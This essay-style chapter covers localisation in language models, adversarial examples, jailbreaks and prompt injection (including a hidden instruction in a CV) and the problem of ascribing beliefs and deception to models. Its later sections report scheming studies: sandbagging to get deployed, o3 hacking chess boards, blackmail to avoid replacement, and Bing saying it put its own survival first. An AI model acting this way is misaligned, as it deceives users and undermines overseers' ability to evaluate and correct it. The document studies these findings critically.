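In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores facts using *causal tracing*, which restores activations instead of removing them. The model first completes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". It then reads the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent the tower, which makes the right answer much less likely. In a third run the researchers keep the noise but restore the original activation at one layer and one word. If the right answer becomes likely again, that activation carried information about it. The results pointed to early and middle layers, and the group's editing method, ROME, changed facts by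 altering weights there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well edits at that layer worked, and found essentially no relation. ROME and a related method, MEMIT, could change facts by editing layers 4 to 9 even though tracing often suggested that the facts were stored in other layers. The result held across several models, datasets, editing methods and measures of success.

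A simplified case shows how tracing and editing can both work yet identify different layers. Suppose every layer adds points to the possible answers, and Paris gets 5 points, 4 from layer 15 and 1 from layer 20. Restoring layer 15 brings back 80% of the score, so tracing identifies that layer. To make the model answer Rome, an engineer has to give Rome more than 5 points. Any layer that can detect the tower's name could supply them, including layer 6, which contributed nothing to the original answer.

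Tracing therefore finds where information about the answer passes through the model, but an edit has to be made where changing the weights can override that information. In a real model, later layers also transform what earlier layers add, so some layers will be easier to edit than others. The only way to know which is to try editing several.

### Language units and reasoning neurons

Ablation has had more success with broad abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a *localiser*, a test neuroscientists use to find the language areas in a person's brain. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each twelve words long, and picked the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences.

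Switching off the top 1% of these units badly damaged language in all ten models the researchers tested. Given "The quick brown fox", one model produced little but the word "fool" over and over. When they switched off the same number of randomly chosen units instead, it still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing as little as 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while removing random units had little effect.

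This is strong evidence that the units matter for language, but it doesn't show a dissociation, because other abilities may have been impaired too. Martin Schrimpf, who co-supervised the work, said in an article by Peterse (2025) that the model could probably still do everything else but that the group hadn't tested this.

Localisers for other abilities gave mixed results. Removing the units they selected did more specific damage than removing random units in only three of the ten models for reasoning, and in only four for understanding what people believe. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) covered 16 models and found that removing units with very low activation sometimes did more harm than removing the units the localiser had selected. As in the image networks, a strong response is an unreliable sign that a unit is important.

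Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by how strongly they responded. They used 46 tasks in four domains and pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two problems by the slope of the model's preference for the right answer with respect to that activation. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and measured the damage to every other task. These are the average losses of accuracy in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights:

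| Neurons removed | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation for every pair of domains. The averages cover 2,070 combinations of tasks, and the pattern appeared in each model, so a few extreme cases can't explain it. The four domains match networks that neuroscientists have found in the human brain. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

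Han and colleagues conclude that language models are modular, as brains are, but their method may overstate the separation. A neuron that is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 gets a score of zero, even if the model couldn't add without it, so the method can miss parts that many tasks share. The modules are also loose, since the most important neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of only 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Plaut's explanation, that the domains rely on shared parts to different degrees, is hard to rule out for physical and social reasoning. It is less plausible for language, where removing its neurons did almost no damage to other domains.

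Other studies found sharing at a finer scale. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located units for 67 points of English grammar in seven models. They found that different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, used the same units. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a core shared by several languages disrupted all of them, while removing the weights most important for one language did smaller and more selective damage.

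### What follows from an ablation

If removing part of a network harms performance on a task much more than removing the same number of random units does, the part contributes to that task in that network, on inputs like the ones tested. But the part may not perform the task itself. Cutting a computer's power cable stops every program, so an experimenter also has to show that other abilities survive the removal.

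If removing a part changes nothing, the part may be idle, or something else may have compensated. Measuring the part's direct contribution to the output, as McGrath and colleagues did, can help tell the two apart. Removing groups of parts can also help, though no one can try every group.

The result can also depend on what replaces the missing activations. In the image networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, replacing a neuron's activation with its average did more damage than replacing it with zero. Rushing and Nanda found cases where setting a helpful head's output to zero raised the score of the right answer. Han and colleagues got similar results with zeros, averages and values from another input, which makes their findings more convincing than if they had used only one kind of replacement.

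Neuroscientists can often generalise from one patient because nearly all human brains share the same broad layout. Separately trained networks order their neurons differently, so finding that neuron 512 matters in one network is no evidence that neuron 512 matters in another. Broader patterns may carry over better. In the six models Han and colleagues studied, the same pairs of tasks tended to share neurons.

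## Software security: find the flaw and patch it

When someone reports a security flaw in a program, its developers find the lines responsible, correct them and send the fix to every user. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, describe this as the basic mental model of many security professionals. The approach works because people wrote the program's rules, so a wrong result can usually be traced to a wrong rule and fixed with a small local change. A network's weights contain no such rules, and ablation shows at best that some part contributes to a task.

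### Five beliefs about faults

Programmers are likely to believe that faults come from mistakes in the code, that careful reading will find them, that a fixed fault stays fixed, that a program does the same thing every time it runs, and that developers can build software to a specification. Some writers warn the public that none of these beliefs is true of AI. The warning is mostly right, but it's easy to overstate.

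Training sets a language model's weights from data, so a harmful answer may not come from a faulty line of code. But the programs that run the model are ordinary software with bugs, and Lohn and Hoffman count attacks on those programs among the attacks on machine learning. Commenters raised a similar objection to the 2024 essay *AI Is Not Software*. They granted that the weights are data, but pointed out that engineers write conventional software around them, such as a program that takes control away from a model when the risk is high.

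Nobody could read all the training data instead of the code. FineWeb, a popular dataset, has about 11 trillion words, which would take one person more than 85,000 years to read. Researchers can still trace some bad behaviour to data, as they partly did for emergent misalignment.

Retraining may remove a failure on the prompts a developer tests but leave it on others, and it may also have side effects elsewhere. Old faults come back in ordinary software too, so programmers keep a test for each one they fix. But a programmer can often also see from the code why a fix will work on inputs nobody has tried, while the developer of a language model can rely only on tests.

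In principle, a language model with the same weights and the same input gives the same probabilities every time. Its answers vary because developers usually set it to choose each piece of text at random according to those probabilities, and they could turn this off. The model's sensitivity to small changes in the input matters more, because adding a question mark can change the answer and nobody knows in advance which small changes will.

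Developers can get a model to meet a narrow specification that they can test, such as writing code that runs, but they can't guarantee that it will never help anyone commit a crime. Fine-tuning on chosen examples still changes particular habits, such as which requests the model refuses, so developers aren't limited to making the model better in general.

### A thousand small changes

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a network that recognised a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change that people could hardly see, the network labelled the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence.

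A model much simpler than a network can fail in the same way. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a certain photograph scores 0.5. An attacker raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01. Every change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and together they lower it by

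1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.

The score is now −0.5 and the model no longer answers "cat". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the score can move by the size of the shift in each input, times the average size of a weight, times the number of inputs. An attacker can therefore move the score further on an image with more pixels, even if no pixel changes by a larger amount.

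A programmer who looks for a faulty weight won't find one, because the attack's effect is the sum of small contributions from all the weights. Setting any single weight to zero reduces the effect from 1 to 0.999. Halving all the weights halves the effect, but it also halves the photograph's original score to 0.25, so the attack still succeeds.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem either. If the 1,000 shifts are in random directions, most cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast in a network trained on handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read them. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images left the error rate on attacked digits at 86% or more. Training on attacked images cut it to 17.9%, but this was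 measured only on the kind of attack used in training.

They believed that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like this simple sum. Later evidence suggests that this isn't the full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are much less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear models were not always vulnerable. The sum shows how a model can fail without a faulty part, but it doesn't establish why real networks fail so easily.

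### Useful but fragile features

Another explanation is that the network is using real information that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image x. If the label y is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that on average its sign agrees with the label. It is also robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

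E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

For example, suppose the ear-shape feature averages 0.8, and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.1. A faint texture feature averages 0.5, but an attacker can lower it by 0.7, to −0.2. Both features help tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. The usual loss rewards accuracy and doesn't account for attackers, so the network will learn to use both.

To test whether real networks use such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training photographs so that a standard network misclassified each one. They labelled each photograph with the class the network gave it, so a photograph of a dog that the network classified as a cat got the label "cat". To a person, nearly the whole training set looked mislabelled. They then trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

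| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, with true labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered towards a wrong class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence, because its visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that relied on them would have learned to call every dog a cat and scored close to zero. The alterations must have contained something that also helps identify real cats.

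This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug, even if their authors were careless. But networks trained on similar photographs could easily learn the same fragile features.

In one published reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that when the new labels were random, robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy, because the alterations had slightly strengthened those features too. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed rule excludes this, since robust features then point to the wrong class and a small alteration can't reverse them. In another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a working model on unaltered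 photographs whose labels were all wrong, and saw the original result as one case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues thought this supported their view, because if a mediocre model calls every green picture a frog, a new model trained on its mistakes still learns that frogs are often green.

The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran built alterations that were peculiar to a single network. They fooled that network 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack carried over 52.1% of the time. Networks trained on these images learned the wrong labels, as a person would, and identified only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

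Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could do this even if every pixel changed by 0.9. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost any test image. Memorising wrong labels can therefore do harm that ordinary test error doesn't reveal.

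Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing them won't be enough while networks also rely on fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and calls the blind spots of one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

Better training might remove the bugs, as stopping early did for the black and white images. Giving up fragile features is harder because they improve accuracy on ordinary images. Lohn and Hoffman describe the winner of a competition to fix this weakness. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62% after extra training on more than a billion images, and attacks on it still succeeded more than half the time. But such a loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues constructed a problem with a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution, though ordinary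 training finds a fragile one.

### Nine thousand papers on one problem

Carlini's talk is largely a history of failed defences, but he began by giving a reason for optimism, that defences for image networks are easy to test. An attack uses the same calculation as gradient descent, but changes the input instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it. Anyone who can train a network can therefore search it for adversarial examples automatically. A conventional program has no such gradient to follow, so people have to search for many of its bugs one at a time.

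Even so, Carlini wrote paper after paper showing that published defences didn't work. In the talk he broke a defence from a leading security conference. The defended network classified 92% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When he ran the defenders' attack on a sample, accuracy rose to 100%, a sign that the test was faulty, since an attack should not help the model. Carlini changed one character in the code to make the attack follow the slope in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

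One bad paper is weak evidence about a field, so Carlini also looked at the best results. AutoAttack, a standard attack published in 2020, let researchers compare CIFAR-10 defences fairly. By that measure, the best accuracy under attack rose steadily until 2020, and extending the trend in a straight line gave around 90% a few years later. Accuracy barely rose over the next four years. By then, the field had produced over nine thousand papers in ten years, by Carlini's count.

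He suspects that researchers made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change any pixel. Real attackers seldom have that much knowledge or control. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a recognition system. The pattern fails if the system recognises the launcher in a single video frame taken from the wrong angle. Defences have failed against worst-case attackers, but a system in everyday use may face much weaker attacks.

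The corresponding problem for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it refuses when asked plainly. Many kinds of jailbreak have worked. Carlini thought progress would be harder to judge here than with images. A program can check whether a network labelled an image "cat", but nobody has a formula for whether an answer helps someone build a bomb. Text is also made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. But he granted that text leaves an attacker fewer possible inputs, which could make defence itself easier.

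### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

Many programs give a language model text from strangers, such as emails or web pages. In *prompt injection*, that text contains something the model treats as an instruction. For example, an employer might use a model to score CVs, and one CV might include a hidden request for a high score.

Security specialists tend to compare this with *SQL injection*, an attack on databases. A careless website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to execute it. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text.

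In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C calls the comparison dangerous. A database treats commands and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritise their instructions or by marking which text is data. But the model itself enforces no boundary between instructions and data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

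He prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who doesn't have them. Developers can normally repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and use ordinary software outside the model to limit the damage. For example, a model that reads text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. If it reads emails from strangers, it shouldn't be able to do anything that its owner wouldn't let a stranger do. When the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

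If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real safeguards may also fail together, especially if they are similar models with similar weaknesses. Layers are more useful when someone is monitoring the system, because an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts gives them hundreds of chances to notice. David C recommends logging enough to detect failed attacks, including failed attempts to use other software through the model. He warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rephrasing, and against any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

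The contrast with ordinary software has limits here too. SQL injection has had a clean remedy for years, but attacks on websites peaked only around 2010, and developers adopted better habits only after about a decade of breaches. Some conventional flaws also resist patching. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws whose fixes came slowly and reduced performance, and old versions of Windows XP, which left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack of 2017. A security specialist who has managed systems with such flaws is better prepared for language models than one who has only installed patches.

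### Security thinking without an attacker

Applicants who hide text in their CVs are obviously adversaries. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about whether security thinking also applies to training, where nobody is attacking.

Yudkowsky argues that a bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, while a cryptographer needs a design that withstands every possible attack. Designing a system that searches for the highest score is like the cryptographer's task, because predicting what the system will do means claiming that every other option scores lower. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's makers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay and others pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Someone used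 to thinking like an attacker was more likely to notice this flaw, even though no attacker was involved.

Pope replies that a security product which blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to avoid what it catches. But a training method that produces good values 99% of the time won't get worse with use. He agrees that users attack finished models, but says a chatbot in an ordinary conversation isn't trying to jailbreak itself. He also thinks it's a mistake to demand that an AI behave well on every possible input. Extreme pain or hunger could make any person act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. It matters more whether a person, or an AI, tries to avoid such situations.

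*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* defends security thinking by arguing that AI research aims to build optimisers more powerful than people. Someone who patches each flaw and then relaxes assumes that nothing will search for the next one. The essay compares this to a prison where guards start watching one office and the prisoners dig their tunnel from another. A commenter on the essay proposed a middle position, in which developers need very low failure rates to avoid creating a powerful adversary, but nothing is working against them while they try. A chance failure might still produce an adversary, which would then be hard to correct.

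Adversarial examples give both sides some support. Ordinary training left weaknesses in networks that nobody planted, so the absence of an attacker during training doesn't make a network safe. But random noise hardly ever triggers these weaknesses, while a deliberate search finds them easily, so the practical risk depends on whether anything will search. Users will search once a model is public. Training by reward is also a search, and it can find answers that the scorer rates highly by mistake. Pope regards this kind of gaming as the real problem of alignment, though he thinks large pretrained models have already brought enormous progress on it.

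Carlini argues that testing a model against attackers is useful even for developers who don't expect any attacks. If a determined attacker can't make the model fail in some way, the model is very unlikely to fail that way by chance. However, a successful attack may reveal a failure that ordinary use would never produce.

### Security habits that carry over

The most valuable habit is to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works, which researchers call *adaptive evaluation*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier observed that anyone can invent a security system that they themselves can't break. Designers should therefore attack their own defence with a method built for it, then invite others to try. If a stronger attack makes the model look safer, they should suspect the test, as Carlini did.

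Reporting flaws is still useful, but the reports need to reach more people. Security researchers usually tell the company that made the software and expect a patch. Lohn and Hoffman recommend also informing users, because the company may have no patch to offer and users can still decide how much to trust the model. A report should preferably include a working demonstration, because organisations that have fine-tuned the same model have different weights, and each may need to try the attack on its own copy. With ordinary software, an organisation can often check the version number to find out whether it is affected.

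Closing a report once the reported input no longer works is less safe. If an engineer blocked the altered photograph in the model with 1,000 inputs, an attacker could shift each input by 0.009 instead of 0.01. That would still lower the score by 0.9, more than enough to change the answer.

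## Everyday psychology: beliefs and intentions in language models

When a hidden line in a CV gets a language model to give the applicant a high score, most people would say the applicant tricked the model. That description comes from everyday psychology, the habit of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. It works so well on people that its assumptions are easy to overlook.

In everyday psychology, we assume that a speaker is a single subject, that its beliefs hold from one situation to the next, that its desires explain its actions, and that its reports about its own thinking are mostly accurate. These assumptions are roughly true of people because each person has one body, a continuous memory and needs that everyone shares. A language model has none of these, but some of the assumptions might still hold for other reasons, so each needs to be tested separately.

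### Who is speaking?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how to turn a language model that has only been pretrained into a chatbot. A developer writes a short introduction saying that a helpful assistant is talking to a user, adds some sample dialogue, and puts both before the user's message. The model continues the text in a probable way, as it would any other text. The probable continuation is something a helpful assistant would say, so the model plays that part.

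The character a model plays can change during a conversation, because everything in the conversation adds to the description of that character and may override it. In February 2023, users of the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine reported that it threatened them with blackmail or declared its love for them. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model has no true self for such conversations to expose, only another character that the training text made available.

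"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, since it doesn't settle on one character in advance. In twenty questions, for example, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model that claims to have thought of an object may not have chosen one, and only has to keep its answers consistent. Suppose an owl, a bat and a bee all fit the answers so far. If the three are equally probable and the guesser gives up, the model names one at random. Anyone who then regenerates that reply will get a different object two times in three, which wouldn't happen if the model had chosen at the start. Letting the model write its choice in hidden notes easily fixes this.

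It is also unclear what a chatbot's "I" refers to. Bing's chatbot reportedly told one user that it would probably put its own survival before his. If a person said this, "I" would refer to one living body, but a chatbot's "I" could refer to the hardware it runs on, the process that serves all its current users, the copy in this one conversation, or a saved state that somebody could restart later. Shanahan and colleagues think a model produces such statements because its training text is full of human characters who want to live.

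According to this account, which covers models without fine-tuning, fine-tuning may blur the line between a model and its characters. Developers fine-tune commercial chatbots towards one friendly assistant, the character users mostly meet, so it is reasonable for everyday purposes to treat this assistant as the speaker. This assumption is weakest during a jailbreak or after further fine-tuning. For example, training GPT-4o on insecure code brought out a malicious character.

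### When Gemini took itself for Qwen

To catch a model lying, a researcher has to know that it believes one thing and says another. A common method is to ask a question in a neutral setting, treat the answer as the model's belief, and look for a contradictory answer in a setting that encourages lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this method works only if the model holds the same belief in both settings.

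They tested this with Gemini, Google's language model. In the *system prompt* (the instructions a developer puts before a conversation), they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When they later told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. It stopped only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

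The first answer alone would look like a lie, because Gemini gives its real name when the system prompt is empty. Gemini may instead have been obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues reject that explanation because Gemini did return to its own identity when the system prompt had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. That comparison isn't decisive, since a model that follows instructions literally would stop pretending when told to, but would have no role-play to stop if the prompt had simply said that it was Qwen.

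A second comparison is more convincing. The honesty benchmark MASK includes a system prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. This prompt doesn't mention pretending either, yet Gemini almost always dropped such MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. The difference is probably that Gemini found the MASK prompts less plausible. It answered the secret service prompt with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing fiction, and when Smith and colleagues asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It also rated the Qwen prompts as much more believable.

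Smith and colleagues conclude that the beliefs of language models depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Part of their evidence is informal, and it comes mainly from one family of models. Identity may also be a special case, because nothing in a model's input shows which model it is. Still, when a model contradicts itself, anyone who calls that a lie first has to rule out a change of belief.

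Other beliefs are more stable, and Shanahan and colleagues suggest a simple way to find them. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that France are the champions. If it gives the same answer every time somebody regenerates the reply, it has out-of-date information. If it names a different country each time, it is making the answer up. A deceptive character might also be consistent, but it has to adapt its story to what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator can play both buyers in separate conversations and compare the answers.

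### Reading beliefs from activations

A researcher who doesn't trust a model's words might train a probe to estimate from its activations whether the model takes a sentence to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two such methods in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024). One learned from sentences that people had labelled true or false. When trained only on sentences without "not", it did badly on sentences containing it, so it had probably learned something other than truth.

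The other method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If the probe gives the statement probability p and the negation probability q, training minimises

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes the smaller one towards zero. Take the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which many people believe without good evidence. A probe that tracks truth might give p = 0.05 and q = 0.95, while one that tracks popular opinion might give p = 0.95 and q = 0.05. Both would have a loss of 0.0025, so training doesn't favor either one. For reasons like this, Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that these methods would find a model's beliefs even if it has them.

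A lie detector also needs something inside the model that is the same whenever the model lies. Smith and colleagues use a chess program to explain why this might not exist. The program may often move one piece out of the way so that another can attack, and an opponent can learn to expect it. But the program doesn't need an internal representation of this kind of attack, because its search through possible moves can find each one from scratch. If a model's lies arise in a similar way, a probe trained on some of them may miss the rest.

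### How well a model explains itself

Probes matter partly because models can't be relied on to describe their own thinking. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the total, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described a different method, in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

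That is how schoolbooks explain addition. The model probably learned the explanation from such texts and learned to add in a different way. The tracing relied on an approximate copy of the model, so the two calculations may not fully explain how the model adds.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can leave out things that influenced the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the right answer into test questions. The hints frequently changed the model's answer, but the written reasoning mentioned them in only 20 to 30% of those cases. Some researchers have interpreted such omissions as attempts to hide something. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often a model would leave out a hint when it wasn't trying to hide anything.

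Other experiments suggest that models have some knowledge of themselves. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles, using examples that never described this preference. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported a more direct test later that year in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*. He added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. It sometimes detected the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text.

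A model that misses four events out of five doesn't report on itself reliably, but a model with no access to its own activations would have missed nearly all of them. As the addition example shows, a model's account of itself may sound equally confident when it is wrong. An engineer can treat the account as a hypothesis and test it, for instance by removing the supposed reason and seeing whether the answer changes.

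### Do desires explain what a model does?

Everyday psychology explains an act by a belief and a desire. A dog that wants food and believes there is some on the table will go to the table. Someone who knows two of the act, the belief and the desire can often work out the third. Observers can assume that animals have some desires, such as for food or escape from danger. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody knows which desires to assume in a language model, so an observer who sees only its behaviour has to guess both its beliefs and its desires. Researchers disagree even about whether training by reward creates a desire for reward.

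Smith and colleagues give an example with Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google. In an early version of one test, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie intended to stop the weapon. But it then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a successful liar would hide. Smith and colleagues think Gemma more likely found a compromise between refusing and giving the single letter. They grant that it might have been trying to deceive the user and failed to suppress the disclaimer.

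Deception can be a habit rather than a plan. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, but a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may have learned that whining gets the door opened. An experimenter can test whether deception is planned by changing what the audience believes. If the owner is obviously sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably following a habit. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably following a habit too.

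### The apes that seemed to talk

The most serious claims about desires in language models concern *scheming*, which Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They argue that research on scheming repeats mistakes from the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach language to apes, though they don't deny that models might scheme.

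A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers thought she had invented a name, but she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. Nobody had counted how often such combinations would come up by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would act as an interpreter, recorded every session and studied the videos. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs, in no particular order, begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

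Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep out computers, and claimed to be blind so that the worker would help. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Weak controls are another problem. In one study, a model told to answer dangerous questions wrongly gave more wrong answers than a model told to answer correctly. This shows that models can underperform on purpose, but also that they follow instructions, which was already known. Many other studies give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes chooses the alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with desserts. If a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better,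 and it wavers between them in the same way, the original result is better evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions than of a wish for power.

Some of the evidence is stronger. In one study, a model read that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of a set of mathematics questions right. Nobody told it to fail, but it scored lower and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. In another, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often cheated, but criticise the study for also counting some unexpected moves as hacks.

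They criticize more strongly an Anthropic experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair in an email. They object that the scenario had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal. In Transformer's article on the dispute, *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, one of the researchers, agreed that the team had kept closing off options, but said the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said they had prominently presented the study as a stress test, not as normal use.

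The strength of this defence depends on what an experiment is for. The blackmail study is good evidence against a developer's claim that a model never blackmails anyone, since one contrived case is enough to refute it. The study is poor evidence of how often models will misbehave. That estimate needs careful controls, because instructions can produce almost any behaviour.

The sharpest disagreement is over words such as "know". One study found that models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models "know" when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues object to that conclusion. An image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They also compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose role reveals little about what the actor wants or will do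 after the show.

Defenders of words like "wants" accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. If a model plays characters that behave as if they had beliefs and desires, then mental vocabulary is the right way to describe those characters. The default assistant matters most for safety because it is the character users mostly meet. This reply is good if the assistant behaves in much the same way across many situations. It is weaker when an elaborate scenario creates a new character, and experimenters then have to show that the default assistant would do the same.

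### The case for beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Programmers do this all the time. A programmer who says that Gemini *thinks* the project uses a different tool will add a line to the prompt to correct it, and the next answer is usually better. Dennett also held that a system whose behaviour this method predicts well really is a believer. To exclude thermometers, he required the method to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device.

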